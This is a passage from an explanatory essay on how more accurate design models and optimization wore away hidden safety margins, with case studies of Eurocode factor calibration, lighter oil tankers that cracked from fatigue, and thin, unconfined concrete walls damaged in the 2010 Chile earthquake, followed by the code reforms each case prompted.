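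This lowers safety even if none of the methods is biased. Suppose the running example allows three ways to calculate the load. Each is correct on average, and their errors are independent and about 10 percent, which the load's coefficient of variation already includes. The lowest of the three results will be about 8 percent too low on average. A search that always uses the lowest result reduces β from 3.8 to about 3.6 and makes failure more than twice as likely.

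Free choice also undermines the main benefit of accurate models. Under the wind study's assumptions, the Eurocode map is too low at about 18 percent of locations. A designer who always used site data would add strength there. If an optimization search is allowed to use either source, it will keep the map at those locations and use site data everywhere else. The extra factor of 1.20 would then be too small, because it was set on the assumption that designers use the advanced model at every site.

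The rules that codes permit already differ in the reliability they provide. The revised EN 1990 gives three rules for combining permanent and variable loads, and each country chooses one. One rule applies the full factors to both loads, while the other two allow reductions and never require more strength than the first. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) calculated average β values of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48 over 810 design situations. The most lenient rule has nearly three times the failure probability of the strictest. It also gave the most consistent reliability across situations, so its low average does not mean it is badly designed.

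Köhler and colleagues note that countries have used all three rules for about twenty years without reports of more failures under the lenient ones. This is reassuring about ordinary buildings, but many of them probably have the kind of unused strength that the British surveys found.

The US load standard ASCE 7-22 has two methods for calculating the wind load on a building's main structure. *Assessment of the main wind force resisting system provisions of ASCE/SEI 7-22* (Kopp et al., 2025) compared them with experimental data for rigid buildings. One method gave some peak loads that differed significantly from the measurements and were mostly too low. Where both methods apply, a search for the cheapest design would tend to use that method where it underestimates the load most.

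### Matching the factors to the model

Teichgräber and colleagues propose changing the partial factors along with the model. In the running example, the better model with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 needs an extra factor of about 1.06 to bring β back to 3.8, if the gap between median and characteristic load stays the same. The member then needs 15 percent less strength than under the old model, compared with 20 percent less without the extra factor.

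Code writers can make the characteristic value stricter instead. For the wind pressure map alone, raising the quantile from 0.98 to 0.9817 was enough, which means designing for roughly a 55-year wind rather than a 50-year one. Teichgräber thinks the calibration is too much work for most individual projects and expects code writers or model developers to do it once for everyone. The result applies only to the wind model used in the calibration, because another model may have different errors.

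The required margin can also depend on how thoroughly an engineer runs the model, because simulating fewer storms leaves more uncertainty about the worst one. In *Designing for wind actions based on time-domain analysis*, Straub, Papaioannou and Michalski derived a relation between the computing effort put into a design and the additional safety the design requires, and applied it to large membrane structures.

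The revised European concrete code, EN 1992-1-1:2023, already lets designers adjust partial factors, though only for strength. Its Annex A uses the formula

γM = exp(αR × βtarget × V) / μ

where αR is normally 0.8 and βtarget is 3.8. V is the coefficient of variation of the member's strength, including errors in the strength formula, and μ is the ratio of its average strength to the strength calculated from characteristic values. With the running example's figures, V is 0.10, μ is 1.18 and γM is 1.15. If better quality control reduces V to 0.07, γM falls to 1.05. But if the designer also adopts a strength formula without a 10 percent conservative bias, μ drops to 1.07 and γM returns to 1.15. The formula thus counts both the gain in precision and the loss of hidden safety, provided that the designer updates both numbers.

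*Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (2026) compared Annex A with full reliability analysis in two numerical examples. Annex A gave a β of 4.29 in one example and 4.98 in the other. For the same members and factors, a Monte Carlo simulation, which tries many random combinations of the variables, gave 3.57 and 4.56. The simulated failure probabilities were about 20 and 8 times as high as those from Annex A.

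Annex A leaves out a small term, which accounts for part of the gap, at most 0.125 in β. The method also approximates the strength formula around average values, although failures occur far from the average. The examples used normal distributions, while the annex's formula suits lognormal ones, and this mismatch probably widened the gap. Both examples multiplied three abstract variables and used a hypothetical factor of 1.60, so they do not show how large the error would be for a real beam.

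The study recommends Annex A for preliminary assessments and full reliability analysis for more exact results. A search that could use either method for the final design would favour Annex A, because it gave the higher β for the same strength in both examples.

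## Oil tankers made lighter by computer analysis

More accurate calculation also removed hidden safety margins from oil tankers. From the 1960s on, naval architects used computers to work out the forces on a hull, then left out steel that seemed unnecessary given the results. By 1990, some of the lighter ships had cracked within five years of delivery.

Private organizations called classification societies write the strength rules for merchant ships. Among the best known are the American Bureau of Shipping, Lloyd's Register in Britain and Det Norske Veritas in Norway. Governments agree on safety and pollution conventions through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, but until 2010 they left hull strength largely to the societies.

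The societies are non-profit bodies, but they compete for shipowners, who pay them to "class" each ship. The US National Research Council, an advisory body, pointed out in *Tanker Spills* (1991) that the societies' rules largely determine how much steel a ship contains and therefore much of its cost. Shipowners also hold most of the seats on the societies' boards. The Council saw a potential conflict of interest in this, although most of its committee thought the rules had stayed technically sound because owners wanted reliable ships.

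### Less steel for the same cargo

Before the 1960s, naval architects knew what kinds of force act on a ship but could not calculate them precisely. They used simplified loads and added margins that had worked in the past. According to the National Research Council, these margins also made up for corrosion, flawed steel, fabrication errors and mishaps at sea. After computers helped designers understand the loads much better, designers cut the margins, even though they had learned nothing new about the flaws, errors and mishaps the margins also covered.

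*Structural Design of Tankers* (Liu, 1991) describes how the American Bureau of Shipping, where Liu worked, expected designers to analyse a large tanker. One program calculates how the hull bends in still water under each arrangement of cargo and ballast, the sea water that an empty tanker carries for stability. Another simulates the ship's motion in waves, using statistics from the North Atlantic. Designers apply the resulting loads to a finite-element model of the hull and then examine selected joints and frames with finer models.

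The societies' rules let designers use member sizes from such an analysis in place of the rule formulas, provided the ship still met the overall standards of safety and strength. For large tankers this became normal practice, and the formulas served only as a check. Liu lists reducing steel weight as the first aim of the optimization, because it saves material and leaves more capacity for cargo. Liu believed that the optimization did this "without sacrificing strength", which was a reasonable claim about the kinds of strength the analysis covered. Finite-element analysis had already helped solve one safety problem, the buckling of internal structures in large tankers around 1970.

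A typical tanker of the 1940s could carry 16,500 tons and weighed about 6,000 tons empty, or 36 percent of its capacity. By the 1970s, a tanker that could carry 500,000 tons weighed about 65,000 tons empty, or 13 percent. Part of this drop comes from size alone, because a larger tank needs less steel for each ton of oil, so comparing ships of similar size is more informative. Vielvoye (1990), in *Watching the World Another Tanker Issue*, reports an estimate by the oil company Shell that a new very large crude carrier contained 4,500 metric tons less steel than one built 15 years earlier. This saving is roughly 11 to 15 percent of the empty weight the Council gives for tankers with capacities of 200,000 to 300,000 tons.

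Much of the later weight saving came from high-tensile steel, which is stronger than ordinary mild steel and so allows thinner plates. Shipyards used more of it in the early 1980s, when they were short of orders and needed to offer lower prices. Deck and bottom plates were typically 30 to 35 millimetres thick in the large tankers of around 1960, but only about 20 millimetres by 1991.

*A question of rules*, an article in the shipping trade magazine *The Motorship*, says that designers generally just removed steel from lightly stressed places, although they could have used the same analysis to move it to heavily stressed ones.

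### Fatigue and corrosion in thinner plates

Steel can crack under a load far below its strength if the load comes and goes often enough. This is called fatigue, and a ship is very exposed to it because waves load the hull some 10 million to 100 million times in its life. For welded joints, the number of load cycles before failure is roughly

N = C / S³

where S is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in each cycle, and C depends on the shape and quality of the joint. Using stronger steel hardly changes C, because fatigue cracks usually start at the weld.

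If a steel is 30 percent stronger, a designer might replace a 26-millimetre plate with a 20-millimetre one. The stress in the plate rises by 30 percent, but so does the permitted stress, so the plate's utilization is unchanged. The fatigue life, however, falls by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2, so a joint that would have lasted 20 years lasts about nine.

Corrosion also weakens a thin plate more than a thick one. The National Research Council gives the example of unprotected steel that loses 0.5 millimetres a year. After ten years, a plate that started at 35 millimetres has lost 14 percent of its thickness, and one that started at 20 millimetres has lost 25 percent. Under the same force, the stress has risen by 17 percent in the thick plate and 33 percent in the thin one. The stress at which a flat plate buckles is proportional to the square of its thickness, so it drops by 27 percent for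 the thick plate and 44 percent for the thin one.

Fatigue and corrosion also make each other worse. If the two plates in the fatigue example rust at this rate from the start, the joint lasts about 13 years in the 26-millimetre plate and about seven in the 20-millimetre plate. Good paint can prevent most of this, so a lighter ship depends more on maintenance.

Stronger steel is no stiffer than ordinary steel, so a hull with thinner plates also flexes more, which strains any attached parts made of ordinary steel. Small misalignments between plates also matter more.

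These mechanisms are not especially complicated, but designers were not checking for all of them. *Ship Maintenance Project* (1995), a University of California at Berkeley study for the Ship Structure Committee, an American interagency body, explains that designers had generally given tanker joints enough basic strength without analysing fatigue. This worked in older hulls because low stresses kept fatigue under control, but it stopped working when highly optimized hulls, stronger steels and much larger ships arrived.

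### Cracks in nearly new ships

In 1990 the Japanese shipbuilder Mitsubishi Heavy Industries recalled six very large crude carriers (VLCCs), all less than five years old, after cracks appeared in the cargo tanks of one of them. Four others were under observation, and the company had six similar ships on order. The cracks were in the longitudinals, the stiffeners that run the length of the hull, near where they meet the frames and bulkheads that cross it.

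In ten VLCCs in the Berkeley database, 42 percent of the cracks were where side longitudinals met these cross-frames. Many were between the loaded and ballast waterlines, where waves and rolling cause the largest changes in pressure.

Cracks in the US fleet were concentrated in a minority of ships. The US Coast Guard's *Critical Area Inspection Plans (CAIPs)* (1991) includes a paper by Stanley Rolfe and two Coast Guard officers on 69 ships that carried oil from Alaska. These ships made up 13 percent of the fleet but accounted for 59 percent of the fractures reported from 1984 to 1988, nearly ten times as many per ship as the rest. The Gulf of Alaska's notoriously rough seas explain part of the difference. Weather is a less convincing explanation for the differences among the 69 ships, since 24 of them had 73 percent of the group's fractures, about five times as many per ship as the other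 45. The Coast Guard found a disproportionate number of cracks in high-tensile hulls and also blamed poorly designed joints and bad welding.

The National Research Council concluded in 1991 that advances in design had "unquestionably" made modern tankers more vulnerable to unusual stress and poor maintenance. It also considered them less able to withstand a collision or grounding.

The Council was particularly concerned about corrosion because anti-pollution rules had greatly increased the area of steel at risk. Under MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, tankers had to carry ballast in separate tanks, whose walls lack the oily film that protects cargo tanks. In a tanker with a capacity of 260,000 tons, this raised the area of plating in ballast spaces from 7,000 to 23,000 square metres. A double hull, which a 1990 US law required for new tankers, would raise it to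 64,000. The existing rules also let designers make the outer shell of a double hull thinner, because the inner shell carries part of the load.

Inspectors had little chance of finding every crack. The Council estimated that a complete inspection of a large tanker could take 1,000 to 2,000 hours of work, but US Coast Guard hull inspections of tankers of all sizes averaged 7.6 hours. GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, reported in *Inspection Program Improvements Are Under Way to Help Detect Unsafe Tankers* (1991) that Coast Guard inspectors might see less than 20 percent of the structure inside the largest ships. Officials also told GAO that owners had cut maintenance because the shipping business was doing badly.

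GAO cites data showing that accident rates for large tankers had fallen to about 2 per 100 ships, roughly 20 percent below the level of the mid to late 1970s. The rates could have fallen even if hulls had become weaker, because accidents have many other causes. One of the worst, explosions in cargo tanks, became less of a threat when international rules required ships to fill the tanks with inert gas.

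### The common structural rules

In March 2001 the American Bureau of Shipping, Det Norske Veritas and Lloyd's Register announced that they would write a single set of strength rules, starting with tankers. The wider International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) adopted common structural rules for tankers and for bulk carriers, which carry cargoes such as ore and grain. Both sets of rules took effect on 1 April 2006. The tanker rules apply to double-hulled ships at least 150 metres long.

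According to The Motorship, the aims of the new rules included stopping classification societies from competing on how little steel they would accept and making ships more durable. The rules included three important checks.

The first uses net thickness, which means that designers check a plate's strength after subtracting the steel it is likely to lose to corrosion. If the expected loss is 4 millimetres and the strength calculation requires 16, the yard must fit a 20-millimetre plate. A better stress analysis might reduce the 16 millimetres but not the other 4, so designers can no longer use optimization to save weight by cutting into the corrosion margin. The rules also give owners a limit in millimetres, instead of a percentage, for when to replace corroded steel. The corrosion allowances come from a large collection of measurements made by the Japanese society ClassNK.

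Designers now have to show that a ship has a fatigue life of 25 years in North Atlantic conditions. The earlier standard was 20 years' service. In the plate example, a designer who switched to stronger steel would now have to improve the joint or restore some of the thickness.

The third check is of the whole hull's ultimate strength, the greatest bending it can resist before it collapses. When waves lift the middle or the ends of a ship, its deck and bottom act like the top and bottom of a beam. The hull's strength depends on how its many panels buckle and pass load to one another.

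All this required more steel, particularly in places where earlier ships had performed badly. Alex Johnston, a surveyor at Lloyd's Register, expected owners to pay for it and said several were willing.

### Auditing the rules

Common rules stop one society from undercutting another, but the societies could still set a low standard together. The Bahamas and Greece proposed in November 2002 that IMO should play a larger part in deciding how strong new ships must be. *IMO goal based ship construction standards for tankers and bulk carriers (GBS)* (Begović, 2010), a circular from the Croatian classification society, describes the system that IMO adopted in 2010 as "rules for rules".

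IMO sets goals, such as a design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions, and functional requirements that the classification societies' rules must meet. It leaves the calculation of plate thicknesses to those rules. Each society assesses its own rules against these goals and requirements, then experts appointed by IMO audit the rules, the self-assessment and the supporting documents. The system covers oil tankers and most bulk carriers that are at least 150 metres long and were ordered on or after 1 July 2016.

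IMO's members disagreed about how to define adequate safety. Some wanted to measure the risk in existing ships and then set an acceptable level, which would have been closer to how building codes are calibrated. Others preferred clearly quantified requirements drawn from experience with tankers and bulk carriers. IMO went ahead with the second approach while continuing to study the first, so its goals contain no target reliability index (β) like those in the Eurocode.

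An audit also depends on the auditors knowing what to look for. Under IMO's draft guidelines, auditors check whether a set of rules covers "currently known modes and cases of failure". In the 1970s, auditors who considered fatigue a minor problem in tankers might have approved rules that left it out. The guidelines partly address this by calling for monitoring of accidents, near misses and experience in service, but monitoring reveals a new kind of failure only after it has happened to some ships.

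### Whether the new rules worked

The common rules almost certainly made new tankers stronger than they would otherwise have been, since they added steel and checks for known weaknesses. It is harder to tell how much they reduced cracking, because that would require comparing ships of the same age and type, on similar routes, built before and after 2006. Officer of the Watch's *Structure Defects on Double Hull Tankers* (2013) gives defect statistics only for early double-hulled tankers built under the old rules.

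Ships ordered in 2006 will not reach the end of their 25-year design life until the early 2030s. But the Mitsubishi tankers cracked within five years, so a design fault on that scale would probably be obvious by now.

Lee (2008), in *Technical Management of VLCC/VLBC Hull Structures Based on Safety Case Principles*, still described the safety margins in modern ship designs as relatively low and warned that buyers had to look after their own interests. Kennedy, drawing on experience of building ships for a tanker company, writes in *Life-Time Structural Integrity and Tanker Operations* that yards working under the common rules still use as little steel as they can and usually choose the classification society that makes the ship cheapest to build. The rules therefore raised the minimum standard, but yards have the same incentive as before not to exceed it.

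Kennedy also explains that the required computer model covers the cargo area with a coarse mesh that ignores or averages brackets, manholes and connections. Designers may examine only about eight places with mesh elements as small as the plate's thickness. They don't apply finite-element analysis to the bow and stern, and yards often design the supports for cranes, pipes and mooring equipment just by using thicker plate. An industry forum has reported more structural problems caused by such fittings, partly because they are not in the models. Minimizing steel in the modeled parts can still cause cracks in parts left out of the model.

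### Competition or ignorance

Ignorance best explains why the lighter tankers failed by fatigue. Classification societies had rules for strength but no routine fatigue calculation for tanker joints, and designers did not know enough about the repeated loads on the ship's side. Nakashima, Kuramoto and colleagues measured wave pressures and stresses on a full-size VLCC because so many cracks had already appeared in ships of its generation. When Mitsubishi recalled its ships, it had not identified the cause of their cracks. A builder that expected cracks is unlikely to have sold the same design repeatedly.

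It explains the general loss of margin less convincingly. Designers knew that steel rusts, that welders make mistakes, and that thinner plate leaves less room for both. The National Research Council reports that competitive pressure in the 1980s favored lighter ships, and that classification societies relaxed their margins further when a designer could justify it by analysis. According to The Motorship, yards played one society off against another to get designs approved, and charged owners heavily for any steel above the minimum. If a society was the only one to ask for more steel, it risked losing the ship to a competitor. GAO found a similar problem with ships already in service, whose owners could change societies to avoid making repairs.

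Owners who planned to keep a ship for its whole life had good reason to resist lighter hulls. But the first owner often sells a tanker before its worst problems appear, so part of the cost of a weak hull falls on someone who had no say in its design.

The order of the reforms also suggests that competition mattered more than ignorance. The American Bureau of Shipping had a guide for assessing fatigue in tankers in the 1990s, so the most important gap in knowledge was closing well before the societies agreed on common rules. If ignorance had been the main problem, each society could have just corrected its own rules. Owners were still complaining about flimsy ships when the three societies began their joint project in 2001, and the societies responded by agreeing on a minimum thickness that none of them could undercut.

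## Thin concrete walls in the 2010 Chile earthquake

Chilean engineers relied on the record of real buildings, which seemed better evidence than the new calculations tanker designers had used to justify lighter hulls. Chile's concrete apartment towers had generally come through a major earthquake in 1985 in good condition, so the 1996 seismic code dropped a detail that American rules required at the edges of walls. Later towers were taller and had thinner walls. An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 badly damaged several dozen of them on 27 February 2010.

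### The 1996 exemption

Walls instead of columns carry the weight of these towers, and the same walls resist earthquakes. A typical floor has a central corridor lined with walls, and cross walls run from the corridor to the facade between the apartments, so the plan looks like a fish bone. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that walls took up 5 to 10 percent of the floor area in the taller buildings of Valparaíso and Viña del Mar in 1985. Few of these buildings had special earthquake reinforcement, but they had enough strength and redundancy to do without it.

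The missing reinforcement consists of closely spaced steel ties around the vertical bars at the edges of a wall. The ties stop the bars from bowing outward and hold together the concrete they enclose, so it can shorten further before it crumbles. Engineers call this confinement. Chile adopted the American concrete code, ACI 318, after 1985, but its 1996 seismic code, NCh433, allowed designers to ignore the sections on confined edges. NIST attributes the omission directly to studies of buildings that had performed well in 1985.

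The conclusions of those studies held only under certain conditions. *Observations from the February 27, 2010, earthquake in Chile* (Ghosh and Cleland, 2012) recounts the findings of the American researchers Sharon Wood, John Wallace and Jack Moehle. Whether a wall needed confined edges depended on the ratio of wall area to floor area, the wall's shape and proportions, the weight it carried and the amount of steel in it. Wallace and Moehle thought that symmetrically reinforced rectangular walls could usually do without confinement, but that the ends of T-shaped and L-shaped walls might need it. The clause in the code exempted every concrete wall and mentioned none of these conditions. The code also set no minimum wall thickness and no limit on compression in walls.

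### Taller buildings on thinner walls

Jünemann, Hube and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Reinforced Concrete Shear Wall Buildings Damaged During 2010 Chile Earthquake*, collected drawings and inspection reports for 34 damaged buildings. The walls averaged 19 centimetres thick, and in a quarter of the buildings they were thinner than 17. Buildings in Viña del Mar from before the 1985 earthquake had walls 30 to 50 centimetres thick, and Chilean rules then required at least 20.

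The ratio of wall area to floor area had hardly changed since 1985. In the damaged buildings, the walls running in each direction took up about 2.8 percent of the floor area, or 5.6 percent in total. Jünemann and colleagues put the 1985 total at 5 to 6 percent, although NIST's higher range suggests that some older buildings had considerably more. Engineers credited this ratio for how well buildings performed in the 1985 earthquake, but it does not show how thick the walls are. For every 100 square metres of floor, 2.8 percent could mean about 9 metres of wall 30 centimetres thick or 15 metres of wall 19 centimetres thick.

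The ratio does not reflect height either. The average stress that a building's weight puts on its ground-floor walls is

σ = N × w / ρ

where N is the number of storeys, w the weight of each storey per square metre of floor, and ρ the total wall area as a share of the floor. Suppose that w is one tonne per square metre, ρ is 5.6 percent and the concrete has a strength of 25 megapascals. The stress is then about 7 percent of the concrete's strength in a ten-storey building and 14 percent in a twenty-storey one.

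In the damaged buildings it averaged 10 percent on the ground floor and about 12 percent in the basement, where designers had removed some walls to let cars through. Jünemann and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the buildings of 1985. But if the ratio of wall area stayed the same, the stress must have risen roughly in proportion to height.

In *Seismic Response of Reinforced Concrete Buildings in Concepcion*, Westenenk, de la Llera and colleagues attribute the taller buildings and thinner walls to the lack of a limit on compression. In *The 2010 Chile Earthquake*, Dragovich and Harris (2010) also point to Chilean engineers' increased confidence after 1985.

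### How the walls failed

An earthquake rocks a tower from side to side, compressing one end of each cross wall and pulling up on the other, then reversing. Many cross walls join a corridor wall to form a T. When the building rocks toward the free edge of a T-shaped wall, the compression there is especially severe and extends along much of the wall's length.

Telleen, Maffei and colleagues (2017) describe in *Addressing Boundary Design for Reinforced Concrete Walls* how damage spread in twelve buildings they studied for NIST. The concrete at the edge of a wall was compressed past the point of its greatest strength and began to crush. Its outer layer fell away, and the vertical bars buckled because no ties held them in place. The edge could no longer carry its share of the load, so the next strip of wall took it and failed in the same way. The crushing spread along the wall in a narrow horizontal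 band, and some walls shortened by up to 40 centimetres.

In some walls, the bars may have buckled before the concrete crushed. If an earthquake stretches a bar permanently and then compresses it, the bar buckles more easily. Telleen and colleagues often found it hard to tell whether buckling or crushing had come first, but ties help prevent both.

Losing the outer layer of concrete matters more in a thin wall. If 2 centimetres fall off each face, a wall 30 centimetres thick loses 13 percent of its area and one 15 centimetres thick loses 27 percent. The concrete left between the two layers of steel is also slender and unstable. *Study of the damage of reinforced concrete shear walls* (Jünemann, de la Llera and colleagues, 2016) found that this kind of failure led to a sudden loss of strength.

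### Tests on pieces of wall

Adebar and Lorzadeh (2012), in *Compression Failure of Thin Concrete Walls*, reproduced the failure in a Canadian laboratory. They made 27 full-thickness pieces of wall, up to 91 centimetres high, and compressed them repeatedly by increasing amounts. They measured strain, which is the shortening divided by the original length, so a strain of 0.001 means one millimetre per metre. The table gives results for ten of the pieces. Strain capacity is the highest target strain that a piece withstood five times.

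| Thickness | Ties between the layers of steel | Highest stress relative to concrete strength | Strain capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm (six pieces) | Yes | 0.99 to 1.10 | 0.0035 |
| 14 cm (two pieces) | No | 0.87 and 0.89 | 0.0015 and 0.0010 |
| 20 cm (one piece) | Yes | 0.99 | 0.0035 |
| 20 cm (one piece) | No | 0.98 | 0.0015 |

Engineers normally assume that unconfined concrete can reach a strain of 0.003. The untied 20-centimetre piece showed no visible damage at 0.0015, then exploded at 0.0016. It had almost exactly the same strength as its tied counterpart, so a check that compares force with strength would have given both the same utilization.

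Every piece with ties reached at least 0.003. Some pieces without ties did too, but nine fell well short. Real walls could do worse still, because slender pieces tended to fail earlier and many of the walls that failed in Chile were several times as slender as any piece tested.

However, uniform compression is a severe test. *Changes to 2015 Canadian Building Code for High-rise Concrete Wall Buildings* (Adebar, 2017) describes two identical pieces, one of which failed at a uniform strain of 0.0013. The other, compressed unevenly, reached 0.0023 on its more heavily loaded side because the less strained concrete steadied the rest. Adebar expects long walls to behave more like the first piece, since the strain changes only gradually along their length.

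Low strain capacity and high load combine badly. The curvature at which the edge of a wall crushes is roughly

φ = ε / c

where ε is the strain that the concrete can withstand and c is the length of wall in compression. In a lightly reinforced rectangular wall, c is roughly proportional to the load. If a building becomes twice as tall while its wall area stays the same, c doubles. If its thinner walls also reduce ε from 0.003 to 0.001, they can bend only a sixth as far before they crush.

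This would explain how untied walls could be adequate in 1985 and dangerous in 2010. Westenenk and colleagues suspect that the damaged buildings could not absorb enough energy to justify the reduced earthquake forces used in their design.

Ties do not fully make up for a lack of thickness. Adebar's team also loaded five column and wall pieces from above while pushing them back and forth. A square column kept carrying its load after its outer concrete was badly damaged. The two thinnest pieces, 14 and 20 centimetres thick, suddenly lost all their capacity, even though steel bent around their ends acted as ties.

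### How many buildings suffered serious damage

Jünemann and colleagues count 47 buildings with moderate to severe damage among about 2,300 concrete buildings taller than nine storeys, or 2 percent. Guendelman, Saragoni and Verdugo, in *Chilean Emergency Seismic Design Code for Building After El Maule 2010 Earthquake*, count about 50 buildings that owners would have to demolish and four that collapsed, or 2.8 percent of the 1,939 buildings with nine or more storeys and permits from 1985 to 2009. Their count is slightly too high, because two of the four collapsed buildings had only five storeys. The 15-storey Alto Río building in Concepción toppled onto its side, killing eight people.

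This is a good result for such a strong earthquake. In *Chile Considers Concrete Code Changes*, a 2010 article in the American construction magazine ENR, Moehle says US engineers talk about 10 percent of buildings being damaged beyond repair in the most severe earthquake they consider.

But the damage fell mainly on newer buildings. Those built from 2000 on made up 68 percent of all buildings and 81 percent of the damaged ones, so they were about twice as likely to be damaged as older buildings.

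The buildings that escaped damage are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. In *Compression failure of thin concrete walls during 2010 Chile earthquake* (2013), Adebar modelled a typical Chilean tower under the shaking recorded in Santiago. The tower swayed little and its walls reached only small strains, which explains why most buildings were unharmed. Many of them may have walls as brittle as those that failed. Treating their survival as proof of sound design would repeat the mistake engineers made after the 1985 earthquake.

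### Soil, shaking and layout

Guendelman and colleagues, who led the work on the revised code, also blame the old code for classifying soils mainly by strength, which led engineers to underestimate the shaking at several sites. In central Concepción, sandy soil amplified slow vibrations with a period of about two seconds. The code's design spectrum, which gives the acceleration to design for at each period of vibration, was also too low for long periods. According to ENR, the shaking reached or exceeded the code's level at periods between one and two seconds.

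These errors probably made the damage worse, but they do not explain all of it. Westenenk and colleagues examined eight badly damaged buildings in Concepción and pointed out that the same kinds of damage occurred in distant places with different soils and shaking. Two of the eight were identical ten-storey buildings with calculated periods below 0.4 seconds, so an error in the spectrum above one second is unlikely to explain their damage.

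Guendelman and colleagues attribute most of the failures in tall buildings to the missing ties. The soil and shaking probably affected which buildings reached their limits more than the walls did, but the thin, untied walls determined how abruptly those buildings failed.

Irregular layouts clearly contributed to the damage. To make room for cars, designers often shortened a cross wall at ground level or in the basement, so that in elevation it resembled a flag on a pole. The load from the full wall then had to pass through the shorter part. In a 2013 analysis, Adebar found that this raised the maximum strain far more than the usual calculation for a single cross-section predicts. The 1996 code neither prohibited nor penalized irregular layouts, so designers could freely combine them with thin walls.

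The 23-storey O'Higgins office building fits the thin-wall explanation less well. It partly collapsed at three upper levels where its structure stepped back, and Westenenk and colleagues attribute much of its damage to shear, a sideways force that causes diagonal cracks. Severe damage also occurred without thin walls in another building they studied, which dates from 1973 and has walls that average 27 centimetres thick and take up nearly 8 percent of the floor area.

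It is also uncertain how many of the damaged buildings fully met the code. NEHRP's *The 27 February 2010 Chile Earthquake* (2010), a summary of a meeting of American and Chilean engineers, states that some extensively damaged buildings appeared to comply. But when Westenenk and colleagues rechecked four buildings, between 9 and 33 percent of the walls had a utilization above 1.0 in shear. The team assigned each site's soil class itself, and for one building it used a softer class than the designer had assumed. Some overloaded walls were undamaged, and some damaged walls had passed the check.

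The most direct evidence for ties comes from buildings whose Chilean engineers had followed ACI 318 in full despite the exemption. Moehle told ENR that these buildings fared well, but he gave no numbers, and their engineers may have been more careful in other ways. The Canadian team of Saatcioglu, Palermo and colleagues also attributes most of the structural damage in taller buildings to slender walls without confined edges.

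### Decrees DS60 and DS61

Chilean code writers had noticed before the earthquake that walls were getting thinner. Ghosh and Cleland report that a 2009 revision of NCh433 withdrew the exemption for this reason. According to ENR, the revision was approved that year but was still not official in the weeks after the earthquake. Sources disagree on whether the separate 2008 concrete code had already restored the ties. Guendelman and colleagues state that it had, but NIST lists the omission of the ties among that code's exceptions to the American rules.

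The government's first emergency rules for earthquake loads, decree DS117, took effect in February 2011. Structural engineers objected that the rules produced oversized buildings. In December 2011 the housing ministry replaced DS117 with decree DS61, to be used together with DS60, which covers concrete walls.

DS60 limits the compressive force on a wall, including the effect of the earthquake, to

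Pu ≤ 0.35 × f′c × Ag

where f′c is the strength of the concrete and Ag is the wall's cross-sectional area. It also limits the strain at a confined edge to 0.008. Designers have to estimate how far the roof will move in an earthquake and then work out whether the edges of the walls need ties. If the strain would exceed 0.008 even with ties, they must change the wall or the building. A strength check alone would not reveal this problem, as the 20-centimetre test pieces show.

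The roof movement comes from DS61, which sets it at

δ = 1.3 × Sd(T)

T is the building's period after its concrete has cracked, and Sd is the displacement the new spectrum gives for that period and type of soil. The committee fitted the spectrum to records of the 2010 earthquake. DS61 defines six soil classes, from A for rock to F for special cases, based mainly on how fast shear waves travel through the top 30 metres of ground. The speed is at least 900 metres per second in class A and below 180 in class E. The new rules multiply the design acceleration by a factor that rises from 0.90 for class A to 1.30 for class E.

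Guendelman and colleagues describe Chile as calibrating its code against how buildings perform in each large earthquake. Later buildings may differ from the ones that went through those earthquakes, just as they may differ from the typical designs used to calibrate partial factors. DS60 partly addresses this by limiting load and strain directly, so designers do not have to rely on the ratio of wall area to floor area. Jünemann and colleagues also wanted limits on wall thickness, irregularities between storeys and the stress from a building's weight alone.

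The Global Earthquake Model, an organization that assesses earthquake risk, lists the 1996 code, modified by DS61, as Chile's current regulation. The modified code will remain in effect until the government makes a new standard official.

### Changes in the United States and Canada

The earthquake also exposed gaps in American rules. Dragovich and Harris point out that the Uniform Building Code of the 1990s had required a minimum thickness at the edges of walls designed to resist earthquakes. It had also barred designers from relying on a wall for earthquake resistance if it was loaded beyond 35 percent of its compressive capacity. Later US codes had dropped both rules.

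Telleen and colleagues report that the 2014 edition of ACI 318 added a minimum thickness similar to the old one, which was a sixteenth of the unsupported height between floors. For a height of 2.5 metres, that is about 16 centimetres, so the average wall in the damaged Chilean buildings would have met it. Telleen and colleagues also recommend ties along any part of a wall where the bars may stretch permanently, spaced no more than six bar diameters apart. Ghosh and Cleland had earlier called for a review of when ACI 318 requires confined edges.

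More broadly, Moehle warned American engineers not to change long-established code traditions lightly. These engineers often rely on a few large moment frames, as they did before the Northridge earthquake.

Canadian code writers made more extensive changes, mostly because of Adebar's tests. Their 2014 concrete standard requires ties near the base at the edges of all earthquake walls, including those in low-ductility systems, which previously did not need them. Designers also have to check how much of a wall is in compression at every height. The standard cuts the maximum axial load by 31 percent for a wall 20 centimetres thick and by 6 percent for one 30 centimetres thick. This removes much of the saving from building thinner walls, but the standard still allows them.

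### Optimization or gradual drift

Medina (2018), in *Observations on Building Damage*, guessed that computer programs had "calculated to the wire" the materials in these towers to produce the most economical design. The recheck in Concepción gives this little support. Average shear utilization was between 0.50 and 0.58 in three of the four buildings and 0.82 in the fourth, and it varied widely among the walls of each building. A program that sized every wall for the least material would have left much less unused strength in some walls and would not have overloaded others.

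"Drift" therefore better describes what individual designers did. They made walls thinner and shorter for several reasons, including parking, open views and cost. Chilean engineers told NIST that pressure to reduce redundancy was increasing. Each thin-walled tower that got a permit made the next one easier to justify. The code set no minimum thickness and no limit on compression, so it did nothing to stop this trend.

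Together, many separate decisions resembled optimization, moving toward designs that the rules did not restrict. This took years, so the code committee had time to notice the thinner walls and withdraw the exemption, though too late for the towers that were damaged. An optimizer given the 1996 code and the price of concrete could have proposed such walls on its first project.

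## Lightweight house floors in fires

Wooden floors in North American houses came to burn through sooner, and residential codes had never mentioned burn-through time as a safety property. The Chilean code writers, by contrast, knew about the steel ties they left out.

For decades, house floors rested on solid timber joists. A common size was the 2-by-10, which is actually about 1.5 inches thick and 9.25 inches deep. Builders chose joists for strength and stiffness. Wood that thick also burns slowly, so a floor could stay up for some time above a basement fire, although no rule required it to.

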